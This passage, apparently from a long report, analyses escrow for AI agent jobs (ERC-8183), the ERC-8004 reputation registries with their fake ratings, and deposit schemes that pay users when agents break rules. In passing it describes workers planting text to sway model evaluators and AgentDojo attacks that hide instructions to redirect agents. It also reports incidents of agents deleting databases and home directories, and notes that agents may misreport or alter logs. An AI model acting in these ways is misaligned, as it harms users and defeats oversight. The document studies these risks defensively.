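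Finally, the worker posts no deposit. If the evaluator rejects its work, it loses the fee it hoped for and whatever it spent. That can be a weak incentive. Suppose an honest translation costs the worker $60 to produce and a useless one costs nothing. Let *r* be the chance that the evaluator approves good work and *p* the chance that it approves useless work. The worker earns 100*r* − 60 on average from honest work and 100*p* from useless work, so honesty pays only if

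*r* − *p* > 0.6.

A perfect evaluator has *r* = 1 and *p* = 0, and that gap of 1 is large enough. An evaluator that approves 80% of good work and 30% of useless work is right most of the time, but its gap of 0.5 is too small. If the worker also had to put up a $100 deposit and forfeit it on rejection, a gap of 0.3 would be enough.

### Who can judge the work

The escrow contract can check who sent a message and whether a deadline has passed, but not whether the English in a manual is accurate. For that it must rely on an outside report, a dependence blockchain developers call the oracle problem. ERC-8183 leaves this judgment to the evaluator.

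The blockchain record does not help much afterwards either, because the standard doesn't require the worker's reference to be a fingerprint of the work or the evaluator to give a reason for its decision. Sun, Xiong and colleagues point out that the same entries could therefore be recorded for a good translation or a useless one, so an auditor cannot tell from them whether an approval was wrong.

The standard allows several kinds of evaluator, and they fail in different ways.

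| Evaluator | Main risks | Suitable jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The client | Rejects good work and keeps it | Small jobs and repeat business, where the client wants the worker back |
| An independent person or firm | Takes bribes, or secretly belongs to one of the parties | Valuable jobs that need skilled judgement |
| A language model | Misjudges the work, or gives no usable verdict | Numerous small jobs where the parties can tolerate errors |
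| A program that checks a result or proof | Checks the wrong thing, or rejects correct work in the wrong format | Calculations, file conversions and token swaps |

The operator of a reputation service argued in the *ERC-8183* thread that most jobs do not need a neutral party and that the client should evaluate the work by default. This is reasonable where the worker can refuse further jobs from a client that cheats it, but it gives the worker no protection in a single deal with a stranger.

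**An independent evaluator.** An outsider has no direct interest in the result, but either side can bribe it. In the example, a worker that submits a useless translation saves $60 and could offer the evaluator most of that to approve it. A client that gets a good translation rejected saves $100, so it could offer more. Sun, Xiong and colleagues calculate that an evaluator with no deposit will take a bribe worth more than its future earnings from evaluating, which may be close to zero for a new address.

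Requiring a deposit from evaluators makes them more expensive to bribe. If *t* evaluators must approve, the usual condition for deposits, *d* > *g* / *q*, becomes *d* > *g* / (*t* × *q*), because the briber has to compensate all of them. For a gain of $100, three evaluators and an even chance of a penalty, each evaluator has to deposit more than about $67. But a penalty requires someone to establish that the approval was false, and there may be no evidence that settles a disputed translation.

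A dishonest worker may also be its own evaluator. A post in the *ERC-8183* thread described a worker that controls two addresses, gets the client to accept the second as evaluator, delivers nothing and approves itself. The record looks like any other completed job. A contract can require the two addresses to be different but, as a reply in the thread noted, cannot check that different people control them. The reply recommended drawing evaluators at random from a pool whose members have put up deposits. This stops the client from choosing itself as evaluator and makes it harder for the worker to evaluate its own job. However, *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) warns that an attacker could fill the pool with its own evaluators.

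Honest evaluators may also have little evidence to judge by. In one test job reported in the *ERC-8183* thread, an evaluator's scoring system returned a grade of D but flagged it as unreliable because there was no transaction history. The evaluator approved the job, reasoning that an unreliable grade could not justify a rejection. The standard would also have allowed the evaluator to reject it.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues tested 14 language models as evaluators on 120 answers to user requests. People had already rated the answers for helpfulness, 48 as good enough and 72 as too weak. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, approved 29 of the good answers and 19 of the weak ones, a gap of 34 percentage points between the two approval rates. The translation job needs a gap of 60. The gap was 26 points for Qwen3.6 Plus, a hosted model that approved fewer answers of both kinds, and 13 points for the tiny Qwen3.5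 2B. With any of these evaluators, a worker whose honest costs are more than about a third of its fee would earn more by submitting weak answers, if those cost it nothing.

This probably overstates the temptation, because a third of the weak answers had just missed the cut-off, and a model would find an empty or nonsensical file easier to reject. But nobody had written these answers to deceive a model, and a worker who knows that a model will read its translation can include text designed to influence the verdict.

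Taking a majority vote among several models helped little. Sun, Xiong and colleagues combined eight models that they ran locally into committees of three, five or seven. The typical committee approved 44 or 45 of the 72 weak answers, about the same as the typical single model. Many of the models approved weak answers on their own, and models can also make the same mistakes. The researchers show that *n* equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, seven models are worth 1.75 independent ones. In a small test by a company that sells verification, posted in the *ERC-8183* thread, models from three companies disagreed on 10 of 50 deliberately hard cases, but two of the three were almost equally strict.

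A model may also fail to give a usable verdict. GLM-5.3 failed on 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it reached its output limit. In an escrow, each failure would lead to a refund at the deadline. Details of the software that reads the verdicts can also determine who gets the money. When the researchers used a more forgiving program to read all the models' verdicts, 91 settlements changed from expiry refunds to decisions, including 67 payments, 40 of them for weak answers.

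A program can check results that have an exact answer. Sun, Xiong and colleagues tested this with escrow jobs in which the worker had to compute a document's fingerprint. They scripted evaluators to approve wrong answers, reject right ones or stay silent. When evaluators could decide freely, they paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of the 16 right ones. A contract that recomputed the answer blocked every payment for a wrong answer, but half of the right submissions still went unpaid because only the evaluator's operator could start the check. Once the worker could start it too, all 16 were paid. Because the failures were scripted, these figures show what each design permits, not how often evaluators cheat.

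The worker still has to meet the program's requirements exactly. In a related test, eight models computed 64 fingerprints correctly with software tools, but nine of their final answers did not match the required format, so a strict evaluator would have refused to pay for them.

Programs can also check a proof that someone ran a computation correctly, without rerunning the computation. Such a proof could show that a particular model translated the manual, but not that the translation is good. A program therefore suits a job only if the parties can define success in code beforehand.

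### What the published code leaves to an administrator

Everything described so far depends on the contract's rules staying the same. The draft includes working code that a developer could copy and deploy. Whoever deploys it becomes the administrator and can replace the code while jobs are in progress, without a user vote or a waiting period. The administrator could therefore install code that sends all the escrowed tokens to an address of its choice. The draft advises against changing a hook after a job has started, because its behaviour could change midway, but the published contract carries the same risk.

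The administrator can also change the platform's fee and the evaluator's fee, which together can reach 100%. The contract applies the rates in force when the evaluator approves the work, not when the client funded the job. If a worker accepts the translation job when each fee is 1% and the administrator then raises the platform's fee to 99%, the worker gets nothing for an approved translation. A client who gets a refund still receives the full $100.

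Escrow does not require an administrator with these powers. A developer can deploy a contract that nobody can change, or an administrator can give up its powers later, but then nobody can fix a bug. A compromise is to require several people to approve a change and to announce it early enough for open jobs to finish. Sun, Xiong and colleagues left the administrator inactive in their tests, so their results don't cover an administrator who abuses its powers. A worker should be especially careful if the client runs the contract, because the client can then rewrite it after the work arrives.

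### Where the code differs from the standard

The draft lets either the client or the worker set the price. In the published code, only the worker can do so.

The text also protects the client from a last-minute price change. When the client funds a job, it must state the price it expects, and the payment fails if the recorded price is different. The published code omits this check, although a shorter code sample elsewhere in the draft includes it. Without the check, a client could see a price of $100 and send its payment, and the worker could raise the price to $1,000 before the payment takes effect. The contract would then lock $1,000. If the evaluator approved the translation, the worker would get all of it, less fees, because the contract cannot pay only part of the amount.

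Before funding, the client must authorise the contract to take tokens up to a limit, and that limit is its one remaining defence. If the limit is exactly $100, the attempt to take $1,000 fails. Software that authorises a large amount once, to save on transactions, loses this protection.

A missing price causes the opposite problem. The draft prohibits funding a job with a price of zero, but the code allows it. If the client funds the translation job before the worker has set a price, the job moves to the funded state with no money in it. The worker can no longer set a price, and the contract will pay it nothing if it does the work.

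These differences also affect the draft's own examples. In one, a hook is meant to check that the chosen worker signed a bid before the client can appoint that worker, but the published code never calls a hook at that step. A developer who relies on the text while using the code may therefore wrongly believe that checks are running.

### What a job costs

Escrow for a $100 job costs little. An implementer in the *ERC-8183* thread estimated a charge of 1 to 5 cents per transaction on Base, a cheaper network connected to Ethereum. The translation job takes about six transactions, which would cost 6 to 30 cents in total: creating the job, setting the price, authorising the contract to take the tokens, funding, submitting and approving. The same implementer's test system charged a 0.5% fee, or 50 cents on this job. Locking up $100 for a week costs about 10 cents in lost interest at 5% a year.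 An agent with 1,000 such jobs open at once would have $100,000 locked up, which may be a bigger problem than the lost interest.

Judging the work is likely to cost much more. Under the implementer's proposal, the evaluator would keep 80% of the fee, or 40 cents. Nobody with the skill to check a 200-page translation would read it for that, so the evaluator would have to be a model or someone who barely checks the work. On a $5 job, the evaluator's share would be 2 cents, which might not cover its transaction charge. Having a contract check the work instead raises the transaction charges. In the fingerprint tests by Sun, Xiong and colleagues, checking the answer on the blockchain took 3 to 21 times as much computation as a simple approval, depending mainly on the document's length.

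The published code pays the evaluator only if it approves the work, which gives the evaluator a reason to approve everything. The implementer therefore proposed charging the same fee on rejection, so a client whose job is rejected would get back $99.50.

Software errors are another risk. For his own system, mrocker recommended keeping less than $100 in any one wallet until an outside audit, a limit that would rule out the translation job.

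### Objections in the public discussion

The first question in the *ERC-8183* thread was why the client cannot release the money itself, since this would be faster and more private when everyone is satisfied. The reply was that it can, if it is also the evaluator. But then the client can reject the work as well as approve it. A better arrangement, which the standard allows, is to make the evaluator a smart contract. The contract could approve the job if either the client or an independent evaluator approves it, and reject it only if the independent evaluator does. The client could then pay at once without being able to keep the translation for free.

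Another critic argued that the worker should be paid unless someone objects, and that the parties should use the blockchain only for disputes. This is cheaper if most jobs go well, but an inattentive client pays for useless work, whereas under ERC-8183 the worker loses its fee if the evaluator is inattentive. Paying by default makes more sense when the client is a capable agent that will check the work promptly, and less when workers are anonymous and have nothing to lose. Neither default protects a party from an opponent who can delay that party's messages past the deadline.

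The longest disagreement was about how much the standard should specify. The developers of Alkahest, an existing escrow system, wanted to standardise only the release condition, a small program that receives the terms and the evidence and answers yes or no. One argument for shared states was that they make it easier for different systems to work together. The Alkahest developers replied in the *ERC-8183* thread that every contract that handles pricing or rejection differently would fail to comply, even if it was better for its purpose. They also wanted a rejected job to be able to return to the funded state, so that the worker could correct small mistakes or another worker could try.

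Evaluators can already be programs, so the draft allows much of the flexibility its critics asked for. Their point about rejection is harder to answer. If a translation has three wrong sentences, the evaluator should be able to ask for corrections, but the draft provides no way to do this on the record. The evaluator can only wait informally for a better file while the deadline approaches and the old file's fingerprint stays in the contract.

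Several commenters also objected to the name "Agentic Commerce" because nothing in the contract is specific to AI, and it does treat people and AI agents the same way. But the all-or-nothing design is riskier for an agent. A human worker who loses $100 to a dishonest evaluator can complain, negotiate or go to court, whereas an agent can do these things only if its principal notices the loss and knows who controls the other addresses. For valuable jobs, the draft recommends relying on deposits or reputation records, but Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that a fake rating in the registry the draft recommends typically costs about 5 cents or less.

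## Whether reputation records can stand behind escrow

For valuable jobs, the ERC-8183 draft suggests relying on deposits or reputation records. For reputation, Crapis and colleagues recommend ERC-8004, a separate Ethereum standard for public records about agents.

One recommendation is that every finished job add to the reputation records. An approved job would count in the worker's favour, and possibly in the evaluator's. A rejected job would count against the worker or be neutral, depending on the reason, and an expired job might count slightly against whoever failed to act. Before the next job, a hook could read the records and turn away workers with low scores, or pick an evaluator with a high score.

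### The three registries

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries, which are smart contracts that anyone can read:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number. In the version now in use, the number comes with a token that the owner can sell, and the token points to a file saying what the agent does and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry holds ratings from clients. A rating is a number with up to two labels for what it measures, and it can link to a file of evidence, such as a payment receipt.
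- The validation registry is for independent checks. An agent asks a validator to check a piece of work, for example by redoing it or verifying a proof, and the validator records the result.

In the first draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a worker that accepted a task also authorised the client to rate it. A later draft kept this permission and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but warned that Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, would still be possible. The permission stopped strangers from posting fake complaints, but a worker could still authorise its own wallets to post fake praise.

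The version now in use has neither rule. Anyone can rate any agent as often as they like, except from the addresses of the agent's owner and authorised operators. The validation registry comes closest to what a client needs, because it would record checks of actual work. But Xiong and colleagues found none in operation on the three blockchains they studied, so clients there had only the ratings.

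### What a worker loses with its record

A record deters cheating only if losing it costs more than cheating gains. In the $100 translation job, a worker that delivers a useless file saves $60. Suppose its good record will bring it ten more jobs at a profit of $40 each, and it would get none of them without the record. The record is then worth $400. If there is an even chance that cheating leads to a bad rating that drives clients away, the worker loses an average of $200 in future profit by cheating, which is more than the $60 it saves.

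This calculation assumes that the worker is stuck with its name. It can instead abandon the identity and register a new one, which takes a transaction fee and no deposit. It then loses only what it costs to make the new identity look as good as the old one. Let *V* be the extra profit the old record would have brought and *c* the cost of replacing it. With *g* as the gain from cheating and *q* as the chance that cheating spoils the record, honesty pays only if

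*q* × (the smaller of *V* and *c*) > *g*.

If 20 good ratings make a convincing record and each costs 5.5 cents to fake, *c* is $1.10 plus the registration fee. If *q* is 0.5, the record deters cheating when the gain is no more than about 55 cents.

Clients can make it harder for a cheat to start over under a new identity by refusing to hire newcomers or by giving them only small jobs at first, but honest beginners face the same restrictions. The approach also fails if a cheat can fake the work history clients ask for, or can build a good record on jobs worth a few cents and then use it to win one worth $100.

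The owner can also sell the identity token, and the ratings go with it. An owner who plans to sell has a reason to keep the record clean, but the buyer may want it for a single profitable fraud.

An evaluator's record may be too weak to deter bribery even if nobody can fake it. An evaluator that earns 40 cents a job would need to expect more than 150 further jobs before its record was worth more than a $60 bribe. This assumes judging costs the evaluator nothing and clients are certain to find out about the bribe.

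### What the registries contained by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every event in the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the registries' launches in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May. They also downloaded the files the events linked to and gathered data on transaction fees and x402 payments. By 13 May the three networks had 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

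| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Median cost of posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
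| Rated agents with any rating left without the flagged reviewers | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |

Most of the registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% pointed to no file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file, but many of these files were copies. In one case, 49,187 agents, nearly all on that network, had the same description of a trading agent. Xiong and colleagues call the listed services "live" in their summary, but they only required the file to declare a service, so the share of agents that work may be lower.

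Reviewers also rated the placeholders. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no file when the study ended. Clients could have reached some of these agents another way, but probably not thousands of them.

### Moving a score

The reputation contract can average an agent's ratings, and a rating can be almost any number, positive or negative. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0.

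Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this particular attack, but raising a score would still be cheap. To lift an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *T*, an attacker needs

*n* × (*T* − *m*) / (100 − *T*)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 70 needs 20 more to reach 90, which would cost about 5 cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that the typical agent needed only one. Damaging a good score takes even less. If an agent has ten ratings that average 95, a single 0 lowers its average to about 86.

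The averages also combine ratings that measure different things or use different scales. On Base, 730 of the 764 ratings above 100 recorded revenue. On Ethereum, some ratings labelled "review" seem to use a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100.

The standard's contract makes anyone who asks for an average list the reviewers to include, and its designers expected other services to work out which reviewers to believe. They never offered the plain average as a measure of trust. A client that counts only reviewers it already trusts is safe from these attacks, but it learns nothing about a worker that none of them has rated. Xiong and colleagues report that the services meant to fill this gap do not yet exist, although some projects, such as Helixa on Base, calculate their own scores.

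### Finding fake reviewers

A new wallet needs some of the network's own currency to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues found the address that first sent each reviewer that currency, then the address that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same source as a coordinated group, even if they were on different networks.

The method can flag honest people. Thousands of unrelated customers may receive their first funds from the same crypto exchange. The researchers left out sources that were smart contracts, but exchanges often pay from ordinary wallets, which their stated rule does not exclude. A platform that sets up wallets for its users would also look like one person with many wallets. Nookplot is one such platform. An account linked to it registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

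It can also miss fakes if an attacker funds each wallet from a different exchange account or through a contract. In one case on Base, a single operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 were never used again. The researchers found this group by tracing the contract's transactions separately.

The behaviour of the largest groups supports the flags better than their funding does. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funding source wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of that network's total, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. These ratings were almost certainly automated. Their purpose is less clear, because 70 is a strange score to choose for promoting an agent. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings lowered the typical score by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base.

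On Ethereum, the flagged ratings do look like promotion. They raised the typical score by 11 points, and by 15.9 points for agents that listed a service, which clients would be most likely to hire. They affected 26.4% of all rated agents on the network and 81% of the rated agents that listed a service.

The percentages in the table are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with a common source of funds, not as a count of frauds. The records are still a poor guide, because even if all the flagged reviewers on BNB Smart Chain and Base were honest, a client would have no easy way to tell them from 20 wallets with one owner.

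### Payments behind the ratings

A rating means more if the reviewer bought something. But 98.7% of the ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all of those on BNB Smart Chain included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 770 ratings, or 0.6%, included a proof of payment. The registry doesn't check these proofs, so a reviewer can enter anything as proof.

Xiong and colleagues therefore also searched the blockchain for payments. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of dollar-token transfer that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The search may have overcounted customers, because it accepted a payment to anyone, not just to the rated agent. But it also missed reviewers who had used a free service, paid by ordinary transfer or paid from another wallet.

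The few ratings with a usable payment record nearly all involve escrow. On Base, 669 ratings cited an x402 payment, and for 668 of them the money went to the same address, which belongs to the Agent Commerce Protocol, an escrow service with the same roles as ERC-8183. A client's payment into the escrow carries no job number, and the escrow pays workers at addresses that never matched a wallet declared in ERC-8004, so an outsider can see that someone paid into escrow but not that the rated agent did the work.

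This seems fixable if the escrow contract writes the rating itself when a job ends, as Crapis and colleagues suggest, and workers register the address where they receive payment. A post in the *ERC-8183* thread proposes a similar record of completed escrows, lost deposits and dispute results instead of opinions.

A worker can still hire itself if it controls the client's and the evaluator's addresses as well as its own. It pays $100 into escrow, approves its own job and gets the money back, minus fees. At the rates quoted for the translation job, it loses 10 cents in platform fees, since the evaluator's share comes back to it, and 6 to 30 cents in transaction charges. Each fake $100 job therefore costs 16 to 40 cents. That is far more than a fake rating costs on Base, but the worker could fake at least 150 jobs with the $60 it saves by cheating once.

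The sums that agents now handle are mostly too small for a reputation record to be worth much. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that Xiong and colleagues could attribute, the median total received was 70 cents and the mean was $16.74. These figures exclude escrowed payments and payments into shared wallets.

In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured x402 payments on Base, starting from the published addresses of 21 facilitators and matching each payment to a token transfer. In the 30 days to 3 August 2026, they counted 11.64 million payments totaling about $639,000, or 5.5 cents each. The payments involved 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, so the average seller took in about $7.60 that month. An honest record that guaranteed a year of such sales would be worth at most $91 to the average seller, even if the seller had no costs. The sellers probably include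 a few large ones and many tiny ones, and the count doesn't show whether a buyer and a seller have the same owner.

Jin and colleagues also counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings across 26 networks. Base had 10.5% of the identities but 79.5% of the ratings, which they take as a sign that people use its reputation system more. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that automated reviewers explain much of the difference. The two sets of counts disagree. Jin and colleagues, using a registry's public interface, found 11,705 ratings on BNB Smart Chain, fewer than half the number that Xiong and colleagues had read directly from the blockchain almost three months earlier.

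### What the proposed repairs would change

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes to ERC-8004, which they have not built or tested.

| Proposed change | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| One standard test of whether an agent is live | Placeholders would stop appearing in searches and collecting ratings | A live agent can still cheat |
| A set unit and range for each label | Clients could compare ratings, and one absurd number could not ruin a score | Fake ratings within the range |
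| A median or trimmed average, with a limit per reviewer | Outliers and repeated ratings from one wallet would count for little | One person can use many wallets |
| A verifiable payment or task behind each rating | Strangers could not post ratings without a transaction | A worker can pay itself |
| A cost for rating that rises with its influence | Faking a record could cost more than it gains | Someone has to decide which ratings are false |
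| A default filter that groups reviewers by funder or verified identity | Owners could not easily rate themselves from other wallets | Attackers can fund wallets separately, and honest reviewers may share a funder |

The first three would make the records tidier without making them much more expensive to fake. With a median, an attacker has to supply about as many ratings as there are honest ones, which would cost about $4.20 at Base prices for the agent with 1,552 ratings.

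*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for combining an agent's records from several networks, has the same problem. It halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full weight only at 1,024 or more ratings, but an attacker could buy that many on Base for about $2.80. It also makes penalties permanent and carries them across networks. Sharing penalties this way would help, because an agent's scores on different networks are currently almost unrelated, but a permanent penalty has little effect on an owner who can abandon the identity.

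Requiring reviewers to have paid the worker would work better against fake complaints than against fake praise. A competitor trying to damage a worker's score would have to buy from that worker for each complaint, whereas a worker who pays itself gets most of the money back.

Only the last two repairs act directly on *c*, the cost of replacing a record. If influence depended on a verified identity, a cheat could not simply start again under a new name. But someone would have to do the verifying, and people who cannot or will not identify themselves would have little influence. If reviewers had to put up a deposit that they lose for a false rating, faking could become expensive, but a judge would have to decide whether the translation was bad, which is the question the client wanted to settle by using the evaluator's record.

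Another post in the *ERC-8183* thread recommends a minimum deposit and a waiting period for evaluators, to make throwaway wallets expensive. This raises *c* from a few cents to the amount of the deposit, if the evaluator forfeits it for a dishonest verdict.

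## Deposits that agent companies forfeit when an agent breaks a rule

Under ERC-8183, a worker that does a job badly loses at most its fee, and it can replace a bad record for about a dollar. Neither penalty compensates a user whose agent has deleted a database or sent a private file to a stranger. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) proposes that the company offering the agent deposit money in advance and forfeit some of it to the user when the agent breaks a stated rule. Although the paper calls this insurance, there is no insurer or premium.

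### An email assistant that may write only to Alice

In the paper's example, a company promises that its email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. Suppose the list contains only Alice's address. The company backs the promise with a payout of 0.1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth roughly $270 at the rate implied by the paper's fee figures, and a reserve of 1 ETH.

1. The company registers the promise with a smart contract and deposits the reserve. The promise has a checking program and settings, which here are the email tool and the list of allowed addresses. The contract stores the payout and a hash, or fingerprint, of both the program and the settings. To change the rule, the company has to register a new promise.
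2. When a user starts a session, the company registers the user's payout address and a public key. Recording software uses the matching private key to sign the session's records.
3. The software records every tool call, with its inputs and result, and every permission the user gives. The company keeps this log, which may contain private data. After each record, the software sends the user a signed hash of the log so far. It also writes a hash to the blockchain about every ten records or 30 seconds, and a final one when the session ends.
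4. The assistant emails Bob. The user notices and files a claim with a bond and the newest signed hash. The contract sets aside 0.1 ETH, which leaves 0.9 ETH for other claims.
5. The company sends the log and the settings to an independent verifier, which checks them against the hashes and runs the checking program.
6. The program finds Bob's address, and the contract pays the user 0.1 ETH and returns the bond. If the assistant had written only to Alice, the bond would have gone to the company and the 0.1 ETH back to the reserve.

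The contract pays once per broken promise in each session. An assistant that has already emailed Bob can therefore email 50 other strangers in the same session at no further cost to the company. The payout is also the same whether the email contained a lunch invitation or a customer database.

### If the company withholds or edits the log

The company has three days after the claim is filed to send its evidence. If it sends nothing, or if the log doesn't match the hashes, the verifier rules against it and the user gets the 0.1 ETH. A company therefore can't escape a claim by losing the log. It could still lose the log on purpose if the log contains something more damaging than the email to Bob, because keeping it secret costs only 0.1 ETH. A company whose server fails also pays, so a payout doesn't prove that the agent broke the rule.

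The company might instead delete the email to Bob from the log before any hash reaches the blockchain. The hashes on the blockchain would then match the edited log, but the user's signed hash would not. The company could also send the email and never sign a record of it. To prevent this, the software signs an announcement before each tool call and makes the call only after the user's program has stored the announcement.

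An agent's own account of its actions cannot serve as evidence, because an agent that breaks a rule may also misreport what it did or alter the records it can access.

If the verifier does nothing, the user can withdraw the claim after ten days, recover the bond and file again if the deadline has not passed. ERC-8183 is harsher, since a worker can lose its whole fee if the evaluator does not respond.

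### What the parties have to take on trust

The verifier must be honest, because the contract pays out based on what it reports. Hua and colleagues note that a company could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the check correctly without revealing the log. Their working system uses a trusted verifier.

The company must also install the recording software unchanged at every point where the agent uses a tool. If it leaves one tool unrecorded, or lets the agent pass work to a second agent that keeps no log, all the hashes will still match even though the evidence is incomplete. The scheme therefore protects users from a company that logs honestly and later wants to change the record, but not from one that plans to cheat from the start. Attested hardware might help by showing which software is running.

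Finally, a program has to be able to check the rule, as it could with "never send money to account 183509" but not with "never send money to people I don't like". Hua and colleagues built five kinds of rule, covering permission for destructive actions, the scope of actions, payments, recipients, and the number or total value of actions.

They then examined nine reported incidents. A permission rule could have caught the agent from the coding company Replit that deleted a customer's production database, if Replit had listed the database tool as destructive and recorded its use. The rules are weaker when an agent types commands into a shell, which can do almost anything. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a user's home directory this way. A rule could have required approval for that exact command, but the checking program could not have worked out which files the command would delete. No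 rule covers the case of the agent that reportedly published an article attacking a programmer who had rejected its code, because a program cannot decide whether an article is defamatory.

### How many violations the checks caught

Hua and colleagues tested the checks on three existing benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads to try to make it send them money or data. In τ³-bench, agents handle airline and shop customers under a written policy. ClawsBench gives agents office tasks in simulated workplace software.

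| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation | Caught from ordinary records | Caught from structured records | False alarms, ordinary / structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 94.4% | not tested | 7 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B | 161 | 91.9% | not tested | 9 of 97 |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 16.3% | 62.6% | 0 / 0 of 41 |
| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B | 151 | 19.2% | 57.6% | 1 / 1 of 12 |
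| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3 / 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 6.7% / 7.4% |

The totals depend on the mix of benchmarks. AgentDojo supplies 427 of the 709 runs, and its attacks mostly send something to a destination that a simple list can rule out. Without AgentDojo, the checks caught 18% of the violations when they used ordinary records and 59% when they used structured ones. Results for a company whose agent serves customers should be closer to these figures than to the totals.

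Most of the improvement came from a tool Hua and colleagues gave the agents, which records the customer's approval of the exact action. Agents in τ³-bench must get this approval before they change a booking or an order, but they normally ask for it in conversation, which a program can't read reliably. Promises that used the tool's record caught violations in 136 runs. To catch many of the remaining violations, someone or something would have to interpret the conversation and judge whether the agent had invented something it told the customer.

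False alarms had similar causes. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to email hotel details to the user's wife and includes her address in the request. The address isn't on the structured list, so the check reports a violation even though the agent followed instructions. Cases like this account for 15 of the 22 false alarms with structured records. In the other seven, the program applied a rule more literally than the people or models judging the run.

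The violation counts for τ³-bench and ClawsBench are also uncertain because they come from a majority vote of three language models. Human reviewers checked 30 runs from each benchmark and agreed with the vote on 27 runs from τ³-bench and 24 from ClawsBench. They found five violations in the ClawsBench sample, and the models had found only one of those.

### The live test and its costs

Hua and colleagues also ran the whole process on the Base blockchain and filed 16 claims against 13 sessions. The verifier rejected the six claims about writes that the agent had permission to make. All eight claims about forbidden or unapproved writes, or about logs that had changed after the hashes reached the blockchain, succeeded. In the last two claims, the company had deleted a forbidden write before committing any hash, and only the claim with a signed hash succeeded.

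Filing a claim cost about half a cent, and recording the verdict cost about a fifth of a cent. Hashes for a session cost less than a cent. Recording added less than 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or less than 80 with signed hashes. Users would hardly notice this delay, since the agents took 3.8 seconds per call on average in the ClawsBench runs. A record waited about 12 seconds on average before a hash on the blockchain covered it. For a log of 10,000 records, the company needed 0.4 seconds to sign and send the evidence, and the verifier needed 0.3 seconds to check it.

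These tests show that the software works and is cheap to run, but not how anyone behaves when a meaningful amount of money is at stake, because the researchers played every role and each payout was worth far less than a cent.

### How large the payout has to be

The deposit condition, *q* × *d* > *g*, applies here to the company rather than the agent. Now *d* is the payout, *q* is the chance that a violation leads to a payout, and *g* is what the company saves by not preventing the violation.

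Suppose preventing each violation would cost the company $100 in extra checks. If users claim for every violation and the verifier confirms 63.6% of them, the payout must exceed $100 / 0.636, or about $157, to outweigh this saving. With structured records, it must exceed $125. If users notice and claim for only half of the violations, *q* falls from 0.636 to 0.318 and the payout must exceed $314. At the 18% detection rate outside AgentDojo, it must exceed $540 even if users notice every violation.

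False alarms raise the threshold from $157 to $176, because subtracting the 6.7% false-alarm rate from the 63.6% detection rate leaves 56.9%. A user who knows that the program's ruling will go against the company has an incentive to file, whether or not the agent did anything wrong.

A large payout also gives users a reason to trick the agent into breaking the rule. Hua and colleagues count the resulting claims as valid, on the grounds that an agent should resist such tricks. Users risk no bond on failed attempts, because they need to file a claim only when the trick works. With a payout of $270 and sessions that cost $2 each, a trick that works once in 50 sessions is profitable. The company therefore has reason to set the payout lower than deterrence requires, or to make only promises that its agent can keep under attack.

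### When the eleventh claim arrives

The email company's reserve of 1 ETH covers ten payouts of 0.1 ETH. The contract accepts further claims but queues them in the order they were filed. If the verifier confirms the violation in a queued claim, the user gets the bond back immediately but receives the 0.1 ETH only once the reserve can cover it, either because someone adds money or because an earlier claim fails. The company doesn't have to add more. The prototype also lets the company choose the size of the reserve regardless of how many sessions it covers.

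A reserve that runs out weakens deterrence as well as compensation. If 100 users have valid claims at once and the company abandons the promise, it loses 1 ETH in total, or 0.01 ETH per violation, so the payout in the deposit condition is a tenth of the advertised one. Users can check the reserve before starting a session, but other users' claims may empty it before they file.

Whether ten payouts are enough depends on whether violations occur separately or together. Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío (2026), in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*, work out the mathematics for restaking, a practice in which people pledge the same blockchain deposit behind several services. Let each commitment fail with probability *f*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If a failure forfeits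 the whole amount pledged to that service, the variance of the total claims is

*f*(1 − *f*) × *G*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*].

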